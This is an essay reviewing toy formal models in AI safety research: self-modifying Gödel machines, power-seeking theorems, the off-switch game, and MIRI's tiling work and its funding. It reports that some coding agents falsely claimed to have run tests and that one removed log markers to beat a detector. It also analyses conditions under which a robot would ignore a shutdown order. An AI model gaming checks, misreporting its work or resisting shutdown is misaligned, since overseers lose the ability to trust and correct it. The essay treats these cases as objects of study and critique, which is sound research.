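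Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that misalignment is inevitable and propose a population of competing AIs with different goals. They argue in the preprint that the probability of all of them turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. With ten AIs, each with an independent 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Models trained on similar data may well go wrong together, which would make one in ten billion much too low. Both figures come from assuming independence and don't depend on undecidability.

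### The Gödel machine and its 2025 namesake

Jürgen Schmidhuber published the Gödel machine in 2003. The machine starts with a program for acting in the world, and with a proof searcher that works alongside it. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and the utility it should maximise. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof of one particular kind of statement:

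expected utility of switching to the new program now > expected utility of continuing to search

The machine switches if it finds a proof. The right-hand side includes every better program that the machine might find later, so a proof also establishes that waiting for one of them isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function.

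The Gödel machine is valuable as a specification. It defines exactly what it would mean for a program to be justified in changing itself, which lets people state exactly what a practical system gives up. It is easy to misread as a blueprint, and Schmidhuber encouraged that reading to some extent when, in 2012, he and Bas Steunebrink discussed how one might implement it. To build the machine, somebody would first have to write axioms that describe its environment, and for almost any environment outside a computer, nobody knows how. The machine would then have to prove an inequality about its entire future, and Fallenstein and Soares found that the Löbian obstacle makes even simple rewrites a problem.

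The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops the requirement for proofs because, they wrote, it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. The system starts with a coding agent made up of a language model and Python code that defines how the model uses its tools. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it rewrite its own Python code, while the language model stays fixed. It then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The archive keeps weaker agents too, because a later improvement may descend from one of them.

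The agents' score on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming tasks, rose from 20% to 50%, and their score on a benchmark called Polyglot rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains are not evidence that the original Gödel machine would work, because the new system has no proof searcher and inherits no theorem about optimal rewrites. They also don't show that the Löbian obstacle has been overcome, because the obstacle doesn't arise for a system that accepts new versions without proving anything about them. But it would have been wrong to predict from the obstacle that this self-modifying program would get stuck.

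If an agent solves 100 of 200 benchmark problems, chance alone leaves an uncertainty of about seven percentage points either way, so a small improvement may not be real. More worryingly, the researchers also found that some agents claimed to have run tests that they had never run. When the researchers made reducing these false claims a goal and used markers in the agents' logs to detect them, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

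A Gödel machine could do the same thing, so this is not an argument for returning to proofs, though a reader might take it as one. If the machine's axioms defined utility as the detector's score, and removing the markers raised that score, its searcher could in principle prove that removing them was the best available change. The proofs concern the utility function somebody wrote down, so they offer no protection if that function is wrong.

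### The power-seeking theorems

Some theorems seem to describe a future AI in simplified form, and readers are tempted to apply them beyond the model. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) wanted to clarify a dispute about whether intelligent agents would seek resources and power whatever their objectives. They proved that in Markov decision processes, certain symmetries in the environment are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power.

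A small example shows where the tendency comes from. A machine can switch itself off, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and then choose among outcomes B, C and D. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes, each giving a different reward function. Switching off is optimal for the 6 reward functions that give A the highest reward, and staying on is optimal for the other 18, or three quarters. If staying on led to a choice among 99 outcomes and switching off led to one, the share would be 99%.

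Roughly, Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position by how much reward an optimal agent could get from it, averaged over many reward functions. If each outcome's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the best of three outcomes averages 0.75 and a single outcome averages 0.5, so the machine has more power in this sense if it stays on.

The words "most" and "tend" here refer to a count of reward functions, so the example does not imply that three quarters of the AIs people build will resist being switched off. People choose reward functions for a purpose, and a designer who gives A the highest reward gets a machine that switches itself off. The result does show that a designer who pays no attention to A will probably end up with a reward function that favours staying on, but it does not show how often designers ignore A.

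The theorem also assumes an optimal policy, which training does not usually produce. Alex Turner, the paper's lead author, has sharply criticised how people use it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for the properties we want from a powerful AI. He later said that the 2021 paper is seriously mistaken in treating reward as what a trained agent pursues. In reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting learns to sit, but it need not learn to plan ways of getting more biscuits. The optimal policy for a reward function may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent trained on that function will do.

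Turner added disclaimers about this to the paper. He had already revised its wording once, after a reader raised an exception to a sentence in an early version, to make it clearer that the conclusion depends on symmetries in the environment. He remained proud of the paper as theory. He also extended the results to agents that are far from optimal, including some that only look for a good enough option. The extension replaces optimality with a condition he calls retargetability. Roughly, an agent is retargetable if changing a setting, such as its goal, can redirect its choices towards different outcomes. In the example above, an agent that usually picks the best outcome would still stay on for most orderings of the rewards.

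The extended results remove one unrealistic premise, and Turner thinks they have a better chance of applying to real training. But they still count settings, so someone has to show which settings training tends to produce. By September 2024, Turner had become much less pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment, although the theorems still held. People can accept every proof and still disagree about how likely AI is to threaten humanity's existence soon. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines how such theorems bear on that likelihood and argues that the leading ones face five challenges.

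### The off-switch game

In other cases the formal result is sound, but people leave out a premise when they summarise it. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game to study when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know whether the action it is considering would benefit them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

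Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, while switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, it can expect

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8

If it defers to a human who always knows whether the action is good, the human allows it in the good case and prevents it in the bad one, so the robot can expect

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Deferring is better because the human's decision contains information that the robot lacks. The result is often summarised as the claim that a machine uncertain about its goals will let people switch it off.

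The summary omits the assumption that the human is right. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, in either case. The robot gets the +10 only if the action is good and the human allows it, and suffers the −10 if the action is bad and the human allows it by mistake. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 10 = 9 − 10e

Deferring is worth more than 8 only if e is below 0.1. If the human errs one time in five, deferring is worth 7, and the robot would do better to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated the assumption and analysed humans who make mistakes, so it goes unstated mainly in shorter versions of their result.

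The same calculation works for any probability p that the action is good. Acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e), so deferring is better exactly when

e < 1 − p

The robot has a reason to defer only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong if it acts. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to control a very capable machine, because a robot that is 99.9% sure of its plan has a reason to defer only if the human errs less than once in a thousand decisions.

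One can also work out what such a robot would make of an order to switch off. Suppose the human errs 2% of the time. If the robot was 90% sure that its action was good, the order reduces its confidence to

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

and it agrees that it should stop. If it was 99.9% sure, the order reduces its confidence only to about 95%. It would conclude that the human had probably made a mistake, and would still prefer to act.

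None of this is a fault if the robot's confidence is justified. Ryan Carey's critique, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), constructs cases where it isn't, because programmers have made an error in the set of reward functions the robot considers possible. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which a robot learns what a human values.) The robot can then lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command, because the command no longer gives it information it regards as relevant.

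A bug in the present example has the same effect. Suppose the action has a 0.9 chance of being good, but a programming error makes the robot certain that it is. The robot calculates that acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 − 10e, where e is the human's error rate, so it will not defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. If the human errs 2% of the time, deferring is actually worth 8.8 and acting is worth 8. The robot would also ignore an order to stop, because no evidence can lower a probability of exactly 1.

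This objection is serious because people want an off switch mainly for cases where the programmers have made a mistake. Carey argues that researchers should look for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small module is correct, even if the robot's beliefs about human values are wrong. The off-switch game still shows that uncertainty can give a machine a reason to defer, but it supports relying on that reason only if the uncertainty is well founded and the human is reliable enough.

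### What a good disclaimer states

Researchers can prevent many of these misreadings by stating the premises of a result, its intended use, and the ways in which the model is already known not to fit. Footnote 5 of the tiling paper deals mostly with intended use. For the off-switch game, a full disclaimer might read as follows:

In the model, the robot shares the human's interests, has accurate beliefs about how likely its action is to be good, and knows how often the human errs. The model is meant to show how uncertainty can give a machine a reason to accept shutdown. It does not show that a machine will accept shutdown if its programmers have given it the wrong beliefs, or if it has good reason to think the human errs more often than the machine does.

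Comparisons with famous theorems can also make a result seem more general than it is. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses Gödel's theorems alongside its own impossibility results, but only as a historical analogy. It states that its results are not corollaries of Gödel's and do not have the same scope.

The placement of the disclaimer also matters. Turner and colleagues mention the environmental symmetries in their abstract, but the only qualifier in the title, which is what most people remember, is the word "tend". Gumbau Mezquita's abstract describes a structural conflict between safety and generality, but he concedes in the sixteenth of seventeen sections that restricting self-modification can escape the main theorem. Someone who read only the abstract would miss this exception, which is the one designers most need to know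 about.

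## Judging whether a line of toy work was worth doing

A toy formalism can be free of mistakes and still be a poor use of researchers' time. Whether it was worth the effort depends on what people learned from it and what else they could have done with the same time and money. People have argued about whether the tiling paper was worth the effort since the draft appeared in 2013.

### One model out of ten billion

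Jonah, a commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, asked why logic should be a better model of a self-improving AI than the Chinese economy. His broader objection was that so many kinds of AI were possible, given how little anyone knew in 2013, that safety work on any one was very unlikely to be relevant. He thought anyone defending the paper would have to show that its model was more than one of, say, 10^10 that were about equally likely to be realised. He also thought that MIRI had better ways to reduce the risk, such as teaching people to reason well, and that safety researchers could wait until it was clearer what advanced AI would look like.

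He expected experiments to make it clearer. The engineers who designed the first bridges, he wrote, had trillions of combinations of materials and features to consider, but once they found a material too weak for any bridge, they could forget every combination that included it. He doubted that anyone could usefully narrow down the designs for AI without many experiments.

Yudkowsky replied that this argument would also show that sixty years of AI research had achieved nothing, because every computer program is different. He argued that the ideas behind one program carry over to others, and that research isn't like guessing a password, where every wrong guess is worthless. He also said that if somebody drew up a list of five key properties that the tiling design lacked, that alone would make the effort worthwhile. He refused to defend the paper by multiplying a tiny chance of relevance by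 an enormous benefit.

Suppose there are N equally likely designs, and a result holds for k of them. The chance that it holds for the design people eventually build is k/N. In Jonah's argument k is 1, while in Yudkowsky's it is a large share of N. But k differs between parts of the paper. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one design in a thousand acts only on proofs, and that half of all designs involve one system approving a cleverer one. Then Löb's theorem has a 0.1% chance of applying directly, while the need to trust a system without predicting its actions has a 50% chance of applying. A reviewer should therefore ask about relevance one result at a time.

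Neither man predicted the eventual design well. Jonah's best guess was a system of many specialised modules, like a human brain. Yudkowsky wondered whether Jonah expected safe AI to rest on principles completely different from decision theory, and dismissed this as an idea people get from popular books about "the wonderful chaos of neural networks". The leading systems are now based on neural networks, and Jonah was right that experiments would show what AI would look like long before theory did.

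Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, was the commenter who proposed martingales. He doubted that an AI could prove its modifications safe, or that it needed to. He also expected researchers to solve most of MIRI's problems as a side effect of more fundamental work. But he wasn't highly confident in these intuitions, and he thought a field makes progress when researchers with different intuitions pursue their own programmes. He therefore considered it reasonable for MIRI to continue.

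In another discussion Steinhardt was more critical. He sketched a small program with a function that chooses its actions, and explained how existing methods could check a replacement for that function. One method divides the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, records every move between groups that might be possible, and checks the resulting diagram. The method rejects some safe replacements, but the AI can choose replacements that are easy to check. He complained that he had never seen MIRI motivate its work with a concrete example, and that the examples he could think of all counted against it.

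One of the researchers working on the obstacle replied that Steinhardt's methods require detailed knowledge of the program being checked. In a long line of machines, each building the next, the first can't have that knowledge of the millionth, because a much cleverer machine will design it on principles the first doesn't understand. The first machine has to argue that the 999,999th builds only safe machines because its own builder built only safe machines, and so on back, which requires trusting other machines' reasoning. The researcher admitted being unable to write down a realistic AI that runs into the obstacle, because nobody could write down a realistic AI of that kind. The case for the work therefore depended on there being a long line of machines with increasingly unfamiliar designs, because Steinhardt's methods would be enough for a short line with familiar designs.

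### A funder's review

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, made the most thorough outside assessment in 2016, when it was deciding how much to give MIRI. It reviewed five results from the previous eighteen months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. The tiling paper was too old to be included. Four of the results were about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that take too much computation to check. The fifth, a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about systems that reason about computations like their own, which makes it the closest to the tiling paper in subject.

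Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of them read each of the four results that existed in writing. The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk, assessed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

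Reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally didn't believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. That last judgment is the most damaging part of the review, given how far deep learning has come in the ten years since.

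MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they lacked the time for enough discussion. If so, their verdict was weak evidence. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed 90% of the time when there has been no progress and 80% of the time when there has. Someone who thought progress and no progress equally likely would, after a bad review, still give progress a probability of

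0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 47%

However, a research group that can explain away every bad review is very hard to evaluate. The praise for Fallenstein and Kumar also shows that at least one outside reviewer had enough time to be impressed.

Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. The funder's reasons for the grant had little to do with the quality of the papers: it was unsure of its own assessment, wanted more researchers with a wider range of approaches, and credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the problem of giving an AI the right values.

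The funder changed its position within about a year, mainly because of logical induction, a result that outside reviewers had not been able to see. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains that an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of it. The funder gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, although its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical. It gave a further $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019). One favourable expert opinion is thin evidence, but the funder claimed only that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. In research like this, one good result can justify a grant even if four others lead nowhere.

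### A chance of one in ten

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of the research that MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which includes the work on trust between agents. He agreed that existing formalisms such as AIXI are unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. He gave the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it matured while others did little. He lowered this to about 10% after taking other safety research into account.

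He gave the low figure mainly because he could find no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone fix or design one. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes his remark that AIXI doesn't seem to have been applicable to real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit. The experiments on models that grade their own work come somewhat closer to what he was looking for, since a formal distinction between intended and received reward shaped their design, though that distinction is far from a complete theory of reasoning.

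He lowered the figure from 20% to 10% because he saw a better alternative in training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He argued that a system is unlikely to reach a very harmful decision if people have approved every kind of step in its reasoning.

Soares answered that MIRI did not expect an advanced AI's code to be bug-free or proven safe. He was worried about early choices that look small but make a system very hard to correct later. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length, and programmers are still dealing with the resulting security holes. But a deeper theory might not have prevented that choice, because storing the length was a known alternative.

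Dewey did not think 10% was too low to justify funding. An extra grant may make a larger difference to a line of research that few others will pay for. Suppose a grant would raise a neglected line's chance of reaching maturity by ten percentage points, and the line would then have a 10% chance of helping. The grant raises the overall chance of helping by one percentage point. If the same grant would raise a popular line's chance of maturity by only one point, because others already fund it, and that line would then have a 50% chance of helping, the gain is half a point. Dewey had no such figures. He noted that MIRI's work was less useful for attracting new researchers to the field. He thought MIRI was then about the right size to keep testing whether the approach was more important than it seemed, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

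### Momentum, fitness and codes

A year later Richard Ngo tried to name the assumption behind these disagreements, calling it "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality* on Issa Rice's wiki dates the phrase to September 2018. Physicists can write an exact equation for momentum and prove things about it, but biologists can't write a simple equation for an animal's evolutionary fitness, because fitness depends on the animal's whole body and environment. Ngo thought that people who favour MIRI's research tend to regard intelligence as more like momentum, but he suspected it was more like fitness.

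Demski replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that this didn't weaken the case for the research, since biologists still want a theory of evolution even though they can't calculate an animal's fitness. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, disagreed. He argued that engineers can build on exact theories, as the designers of satellite navigation did with relativity, but he could think of hardly any practical benefit from a better mathematical account of what makes a particular animal fit. He thought someone who wants to know how antidepressants work would do better to study animals that have taken them.

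Another participant suggested cryptography as a better comparison. People had used codes since ancient times, but in the 1930s cryptography still had almost no theory, and an observer might have concluded that it was too messy to have one. Today cryptographers can show that many different protocols are secure if a few mathematical conjectures are true. Nobody has proved the conjectures, but having so few makes it much clearer what to worry about.

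A cryptographic proof helps an engineer because its assumptions are about a specific calculation, such as factorising a large number, and anyone can test them by attempting it. The best tiling theorem of 2025 assumes that an agent already values its unknown future choice correctly, and nobody knows how to check that for a trained network. Until someone does, the theorem can guide research, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether a system is safe.

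The debate was partly a misunderstanding. A participant who later reviewed it concluded that Shah and Demski had meant different things by "realism", and according to Issa Rice's wiki, people don't even agree on what the disagreement is about.

### Who does the work now

MIRI added a research programme on machine learning in 2016 and kept its older one. In the following years, its staff described the older programme's purpose as "deconfusion", meaning resolving their confusion about concepts such as agency before trying to build anything with them. Rice and Manheim collect several of these statements. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that most of the benefit comes from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they are unsolved, and that the complicated parts of a solution will not carry over to real AI. Demski wrote in 2018 that he did not believe in one true decision theory, but that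 safety work seemed fairly hopeless while people were still so confused.

Few people still work on tiling. When Demski was recruiting collaborators for a project in early 2025, he wrote that he knew of nobody else from the earlier work who had continued with it. He had no funding and asked for donations. He had also lost interest in the Löbian approach, because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious.

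His reasons for continuing are broader than those from 2013. If an AI would remove its safety constraints if it could, its makers are in effect fighting it, so he thinks they should build constraints the AI would choose to keep, even if they never intend to let it modify itself. He also hopes that a theory of when one mind can justifiably trust another will eventually cover people trusting machines. He admits that tiling results are far from yielding any advice that isn't obvious.

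Agent foundations as a whole has more support than tiling. In 2026 an organisation called Resolution, formerly Sequent, was recruiting for it. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo credits Resolution with taking seriously the idea that deep, principled theories of intelligence are waiting to be discovered. Ngo wrote the 2018 critique, but his own research has since moved towards foundational questions more than he expected. He worries, however, that Resolution's plan to automate alignment research will produce a lot of progress in AI capabilities, because building an automated alignment researcher is so similar to building an automated capabilities researcher. Ngo also supports researchers with his own money. In *ricraz's Shortform*, writing as ricraz, he says he has become somewhat sceptical of funding conferences in general, but less so of funding those on agent foundations.

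### The 2013 model beside present practice

AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. They write code, run experiments and help grade the results, and developers use training and testing to decide what to keep. The situation that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff idealised therefore partly exists, so we can compare their assumptions with it.

| Assumption in the 2013 model | Present practice | Verdict |
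|---|---|---|
| The successor may be cleverer than the parent | New models usually outperform the models that helped to build them | Holds |
| The parent cannot predict the successor's exact actions | Developers can watch a new model in tests, but cannot predict what it will do in every later situation | Mostly holds |
| The parent acts only on proof | Developers rely on test results and judgement | Fails |
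| The world has known rules and no chance | Training and use both involve a great deal of uncertainty | Fails |
| The goal is exact, and either met or not | Developers train on examples, ratings and scores that approximate what they want | Fails |
| The parent alone approves the successor | People approve new models, often with help from AI systems | Fails for now |
| Parent and successor share a goal | Developers cannot verify what goals, if any, a trained model has | Undecided |
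| The line of successors is very long | There have been few generations so far, with people checking each one | Undecided |

Testing lies between simulation and abstract trust. A developer can run the new model on thousands of cases, but these are only a sample of the cases it will encounter. The sample is a poor guide if the model behaves differently when tested or learns to defeat the test, like the coding agent that removed the markers from its logs.

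Whether testing is enough depends on the number of generations, because independent risks accumulate. If each new generation has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the total risk over 20 generations is about 18%, which is far too high. At one in 10,000 per generation, the total is only about 0.2%. About 30,000 trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, if the trials matched real use, and developers could run that many for some kinds of failure. But if automation produces 10,000 successive unchecked changes, the same rate gives a total risk of about 63%. The old argument for something stronger than testing is weak today, but it could become important if people stop reviewing the changes.

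Steinhardt objected in 2013 that MIRI treated self-modification as too separate from everything else, because any learning program constantly modifies itself. A training run, for example, makes an enormous number of small changes to a network, and no agent inside it decides whether to accept each one. A commenter on Demski's project therefore suggested concentrating on systems that keep a fixed learning algorithm, however capable the learned system becomes, and thought current deep learning was a clear example. Demski answered that if nobody understands what such a system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. Which of them is right depends on what trained networks contain.

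It is also unclear how long people will keep approving new models themselves. A developer who accepts a thousand changes because an AI reviewer recommends them is relying on the reviewer's judgement. The developer, not the machine, then needs grounds for trusting reasoning too long to follow, and the 2013 proofs provide none.

Four of the eight assumptions fail, so the table comes close to the list of five missing properties that Yudkowsky said would make the effort worthwhile. He and Herreshoff had already noted in the paper that they lacked a good account of agents that use probabilities. But people learned most of the rest by building trained systems, which they would have done without the paper.

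### Questions for a funder or reviewer

A line of work is easier to judge once it is clear what it is supposed to achieve. Rice and Manheim separate four arguments for this research. The most modest is that it improves understanding of some topics relevant to safety, without being more important than other research. Another is that nobody can align advanced AI while still confused about agency. The remaining two require an exact theory. In one, the theory would let people build at least one AI that they understand. In the other, it would let them predict any AI, including a trained network that nobody designed in detail. Rice and Manheim compare these two arguments to "there exists" and "for all".

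Showing that tiling theorems cannot predict a language model's behavior refutes only the claim that they can, which no MIRI researcher seems to have made. Nor does the fact that the paper clarified some concepts establish that the work deserves priority. The tiling paper describes its aim as reducing confusion, so a fair reviewer would judge it mainly by whether people now think more clearly about trust between agents.

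One sign that toy work was worth doing is that its problem statement still applies when the formalism changes. Researchers kept the demand that an agent trust a successor without predicting it when they moved from proof to probability, and they still use it to reject theorems that are too easy to prove. But the Löbian obstacle, which gave the paper its title, is no longer the central problem, even for Demski.

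A reviewer can also ask who has used the results, and should count people outside the community that produced them separately. Demski and colleagues build directly on the tiling paper's question, and Payor has a result that addresses it, but they all belong to the same small community. Widespread use by engineers or researchers in other fields would be stronger evidence of value, because they have less reason to be loyal to the approach. The reviewers' praise for Fallenstein and Kumar's work shows that outsiders can recognise good work in this area, but it doesn't show that they use it.

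The final chapters of the 2013 paper list two misfits as open problems: how to describe tiling agents that use probabilities, and how to describe ones with limited computing power. Twelve years later, there are tiling theorems for agents that use probabilities, but they rest on assumptions that the researchers who proved them consider too strong. For agents with limited computing power, researchers have logical induction and Critch's bounded proofs, but no convincing theory of self-modification. This progress is real but slow, and perhaps not bad given how few people work on the problem.

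Rocketry shows what a more successful idealisation looks like. A grant abstract published by the Future of Life Institute proposes to build toy models of AI alignment, and compares them to the rocket equation that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived in 1903 for ideal conditions. The equation gives a rocket's gain in speed as

exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel)

If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second and the full rocket weighs ten times as much as the empty one, the rocket gains about 6.9 kilometres per second. A low orbit requires about 7.8, so this rocket can't reach one by itself, and gravity and air resistance, which the equation ignores, would reduce the gain further. An engineer can conclude that the rocket needs better fuel, a lighter structure or several stages. The tiling paper offers no comparable lesson, partly because it adds the requirement of proof, so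 a real machine may succeed even if the ideal one fails.

A funder may still support work that does poorly on these questions, for the sake of variety. According to a comment quoted in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a research direction is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions, and MIRI relied on a combination that nobody else was exploring. This is a good argument for a small grant but a poor one for a large grant, because a few researchers may be enough to find out whether the assumptions are productive, and the same argument could be made for almost any neglected idea.

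Some research may also do harm by advancing AI capabilities faster than safety. Rice and Manheim report that Wei Dai gave this concern as a reason for stopping his work on decision theory. The objection is weak against the Löbian repairs, which nobody could use to build a more capable machine, but it would become serious if the field found the exact theory of agency that some of its members hope for.

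Whatever criteria a funder uses, it should set them before the results arrive. Open Philanthropy did this in 2016, when it wrote that it would probably need a stronger case for the work's relevance, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit to renew its support two years later. For tiling research today, a reasonable condition might be a theorem with at least one central assumption that researchers can test on a small trained model. Failure to produce one within a few years would be a good reason to try another approach, though it would not show that the problem is unimportant.
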